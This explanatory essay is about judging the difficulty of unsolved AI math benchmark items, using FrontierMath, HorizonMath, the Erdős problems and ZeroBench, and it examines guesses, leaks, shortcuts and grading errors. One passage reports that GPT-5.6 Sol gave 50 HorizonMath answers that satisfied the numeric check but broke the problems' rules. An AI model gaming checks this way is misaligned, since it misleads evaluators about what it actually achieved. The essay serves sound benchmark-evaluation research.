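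Two of the five conjectures were false. Decades of failed attempts to prove a false statement say very little about how hard it is to disprove, so an expert who counts them as evidence of difficulty may rate the problem too high. For items that ask for a proof or a disproof, experts could therefore give two ratings, one for each outcome, and estimate the chance that the statement is true.

The requirement to write solutions in Lean may also have kept some problems unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page written proof, but a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from one deep result that Lean's library lacked. A rating of the mathematics alone would greatly underestimate the difficulty of such an item.

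Nobody has yet tested whether the problems Bloom selected are harder for models than the ones he left out. That would require running the same model on the nearly 600 other open problems, which would cost up to about $176,000 with the same limit. Erdős attached prizes to some problems according to how important or difficult he thought they were, so the amounts are ratings made decades in advance. Comparing them with the order in which models solve the problems would cost little, but five successes are too few for that comparison.

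HorizonMath has ratings for individual problems. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes 113 problems whose answers a program can check. AI agents found many of the problems in the research literature but didn't write them, and experts made the final selection. Level 0 contains ten problems that people have already solved. Wang and colleagues judged that Level 1 problems were probably solvable with known techniques, that Level 2 problems needed significant new insights, and that solving a Level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough.

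GPT-5.4 Pro solved three of the open problems, all at Level 1. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, solved those three and another three at Level 2. No model solved a Level 3 problem. Models solved the problems in the order of their ratings, though six problems are limited evidence.

The methods also fit the lowest level. One Level 1 problem asks for 128 thin triangles that overlap to cover as little area as possible. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a program that adjusted their positions step by step and reduced the best known area by 4.9%. This was a patient application of a known technique, roughly as the rating predicted.

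Still, the levels don't order every problem correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed three of the ten Level 0 problems, which people had already solved, but it solved three problems rated as needing significant new insights. Overall, it solved a much larger share of the Level 0 problems (7 of 10) than of the open problems (6 of 103). The gap is about 3.6 logits, though some open problems may have no answer of the required form. Wang and colleagues call the levels subjective, and they don't say that they fixed every level before the first results, which a fair test would require.

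Epoch AI collected more detailed judgements in advance for FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose first 14 problems it released in early 2026. The mathematicians who contributed the problems estimated how many people had seriously tried each one, from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the most suitable mathematician, working full time, would need for a 50% chance of solving it. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and Epoch AI notes that the contributors thought these guesses might be no better than noise.

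Yang-Hui He counted the solved problems by importance, not difficulty. Comparing the time estimates with which problems were solved would be a better test, since the estimates were made for individual problems before they were solved, but neither Epoch AI nor He makes this comparison.

In Epoch AI's first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants of the problems when the variants had known answers. On the real problems, they sometimes identified the question as open and stopped trying. Such a failure reflects the problem's reputation more than its difficulty. Generated items have no reputation, so a model has less reason to stop trying, and a score of zero may be slightly stronger evidence that they are hard.

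### Guesses, leaks and shortcuts

A model's first success on an item doesn't always mean the item was easier than its rating. The model may have guessed the answer, seen it in training, or reached it by a route the author didn't intend.

Lucky guesses become likely when many models make many attempts. FrontierMath aimed for problems with less than a 1% chance of a correct guess. If the designer's thirty items had exactly a 1% chance, 80 attempts at each would produce at least one lucky success on about 17 of them. Repeating the test addresses this, because at a true pass rate of 1%, two or more successes in ten fresh attempts would happen only 0.4% of the time.

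ZeroBench reports the percentage of questions a model gets right at least once in five attempts and the percentage it gets right all five times. A model with a 4.1% chance on every question would get 19% of them right at least once, but would almost never get the same question right five times. The best five-out-of-five score is 6%, so models must be able to answer at least some of the questions reliably. It is impossible to tell from the two percentages how many of the rest were luck.

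Leaked answers are harder to detect, but comparing a model's scores on items its developer has and has not seen can help. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro on 48 Tier 4 problems, and OpenAI has access to 28 of them, along with their solutions. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back. If leaked solutions had driven the result, the model should have done better on the 28. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

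Another way to prevent leaks is to use solved problems whose solutions are unpublished. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested AI systems on ten such problems from mathematicians' own research. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, at least one system received a passing grade on seven of them. The systems couldn't have memorized published proofs, because there were none, and every problem they failed was known to be solvable.

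An open problem has no complete solution that could leak into training data until somebody solves it. For its Erdős set, Epoch AI therefore plans to leave out problems that were solved before a new model's training data ends. It removes solved problems from its Open Problems collection altogether. Both rules protect later tests, but a designer who follows them should keep the old ratings and results, because only the removed items can be used to check whether the ratings were accurate.

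Unlike a guess or a leak, a shortcut can make the item itself easier than its author thought. The mathematician Jay Pantone wrote two Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 solved relatively early. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to both were valid but used numerical shortcuts that Pantone hadn't intended. Those problems should get lower difficulty ratings, but the solutions don't show that the model has mastered the theory the problems were meant to test.

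Problems with short, definite answers may be especially open to this. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, the author suspects that the form of the answers explains much of the difference between models' FrontierMath scores and their results on the author's own tests. A model can sometimes find a number without being able to prove that it is right. But skipping the proof can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Another Tier 4 problem was still unsolved at the time, and its author thought that models failed because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. Such an item is perhaps much easier for models that check their work, so a small change in model behavior could be enough to solve it.

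In HorizonMath, shortcuts far outnumbered real solutions. Many of its problems ask for an exact formula, and a program compares the formula's value with a known decimal. A language model then rejects answers that merely compute the number, for example by numerical integration. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, solved 10 problems properly and gave 50 answers that matched the number but broke the rules. Without the language model's check, the designer would have counted 60 of the 113 problems as solved and concluded that most of the ratings were far too high.

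Grading errors can also make an item look harder than it is. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch found in January 2026 that a faulty grader had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem that several models had already solved. If the designer dates the first solution by the score rather than the answer, such an item will seem to have been solved later than it was.

### Which estimates have had a real test

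Of the four substitutes for a pass rate, only expert judgement has been tested, even roughly, on items that were unsolved when they were rated.

| Estimate | Closest available test | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction by the generator or another model | Agreement with human labels and with known results | Written by people |
| Features of the item | Predictions for tasks withheld from the fit | Mostly written by people |
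| Easier variants | Forecasts for longer variants, with the same models | Mostly generated by programs |
| Expert judgement | Later successes on competition problems and open research problems | Written by people |

The tests of expert judgement are still weak. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison of competition problems, success fell as the ratings rose, but only three problems were in the unsolved group. HorizonMath adds six successes, and the Open Problems tiers measure importance rather than difficulty. Together, the results suggest that experts can separate broad classes of problems, such as those solvable with known techniques and those that need a breakthrough. They provide almost no evidence that experts can rank problems within a class.

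The studies of model predictions and item features measured agreement mostly on items that had been solved at least once, so they can't show whether a judge's ranking would hold among items that every solver failed. Extrapolation has faced a slightly harder test. Mittal's data allow forecasts for variants longer than those used in the fit, and these forecasts were mostly too optimistic. But this tested the same models on longer items, while the designer needs to know about later models.

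There appears to be no published test in which someone rated unsolved generated items and a later model then attempted them. The nearest candidates are in MathArena's research collections. For one of these, ArXivLean, a language model translates statements from the summaries of recent papers into Lean, and a human expert checks the result. GPT-5.5, the leading model on the test, proved only seven of the 41 statements (17%). People discovered the underlying theorems, so the items are only partly generated, but anyone could rate the 34 unsolved ones today.

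The designer can run a first test of the ratings without waiting for the next model, because older models are often still available. The generator writes new items, the designer keeps those that every model from 2024 fails, and a judge from the same period rates their difficulty. The designer then compares the ratings with how models from 2026 perform on the items. Because the items are new, neither the judge nor the solvers can have seen them in training, as they might have seen old competition problems. The judge must also be an old model, since a recent one might solve the items and use that knowledge in its ratings, which no judge can do for today's unsolved items.
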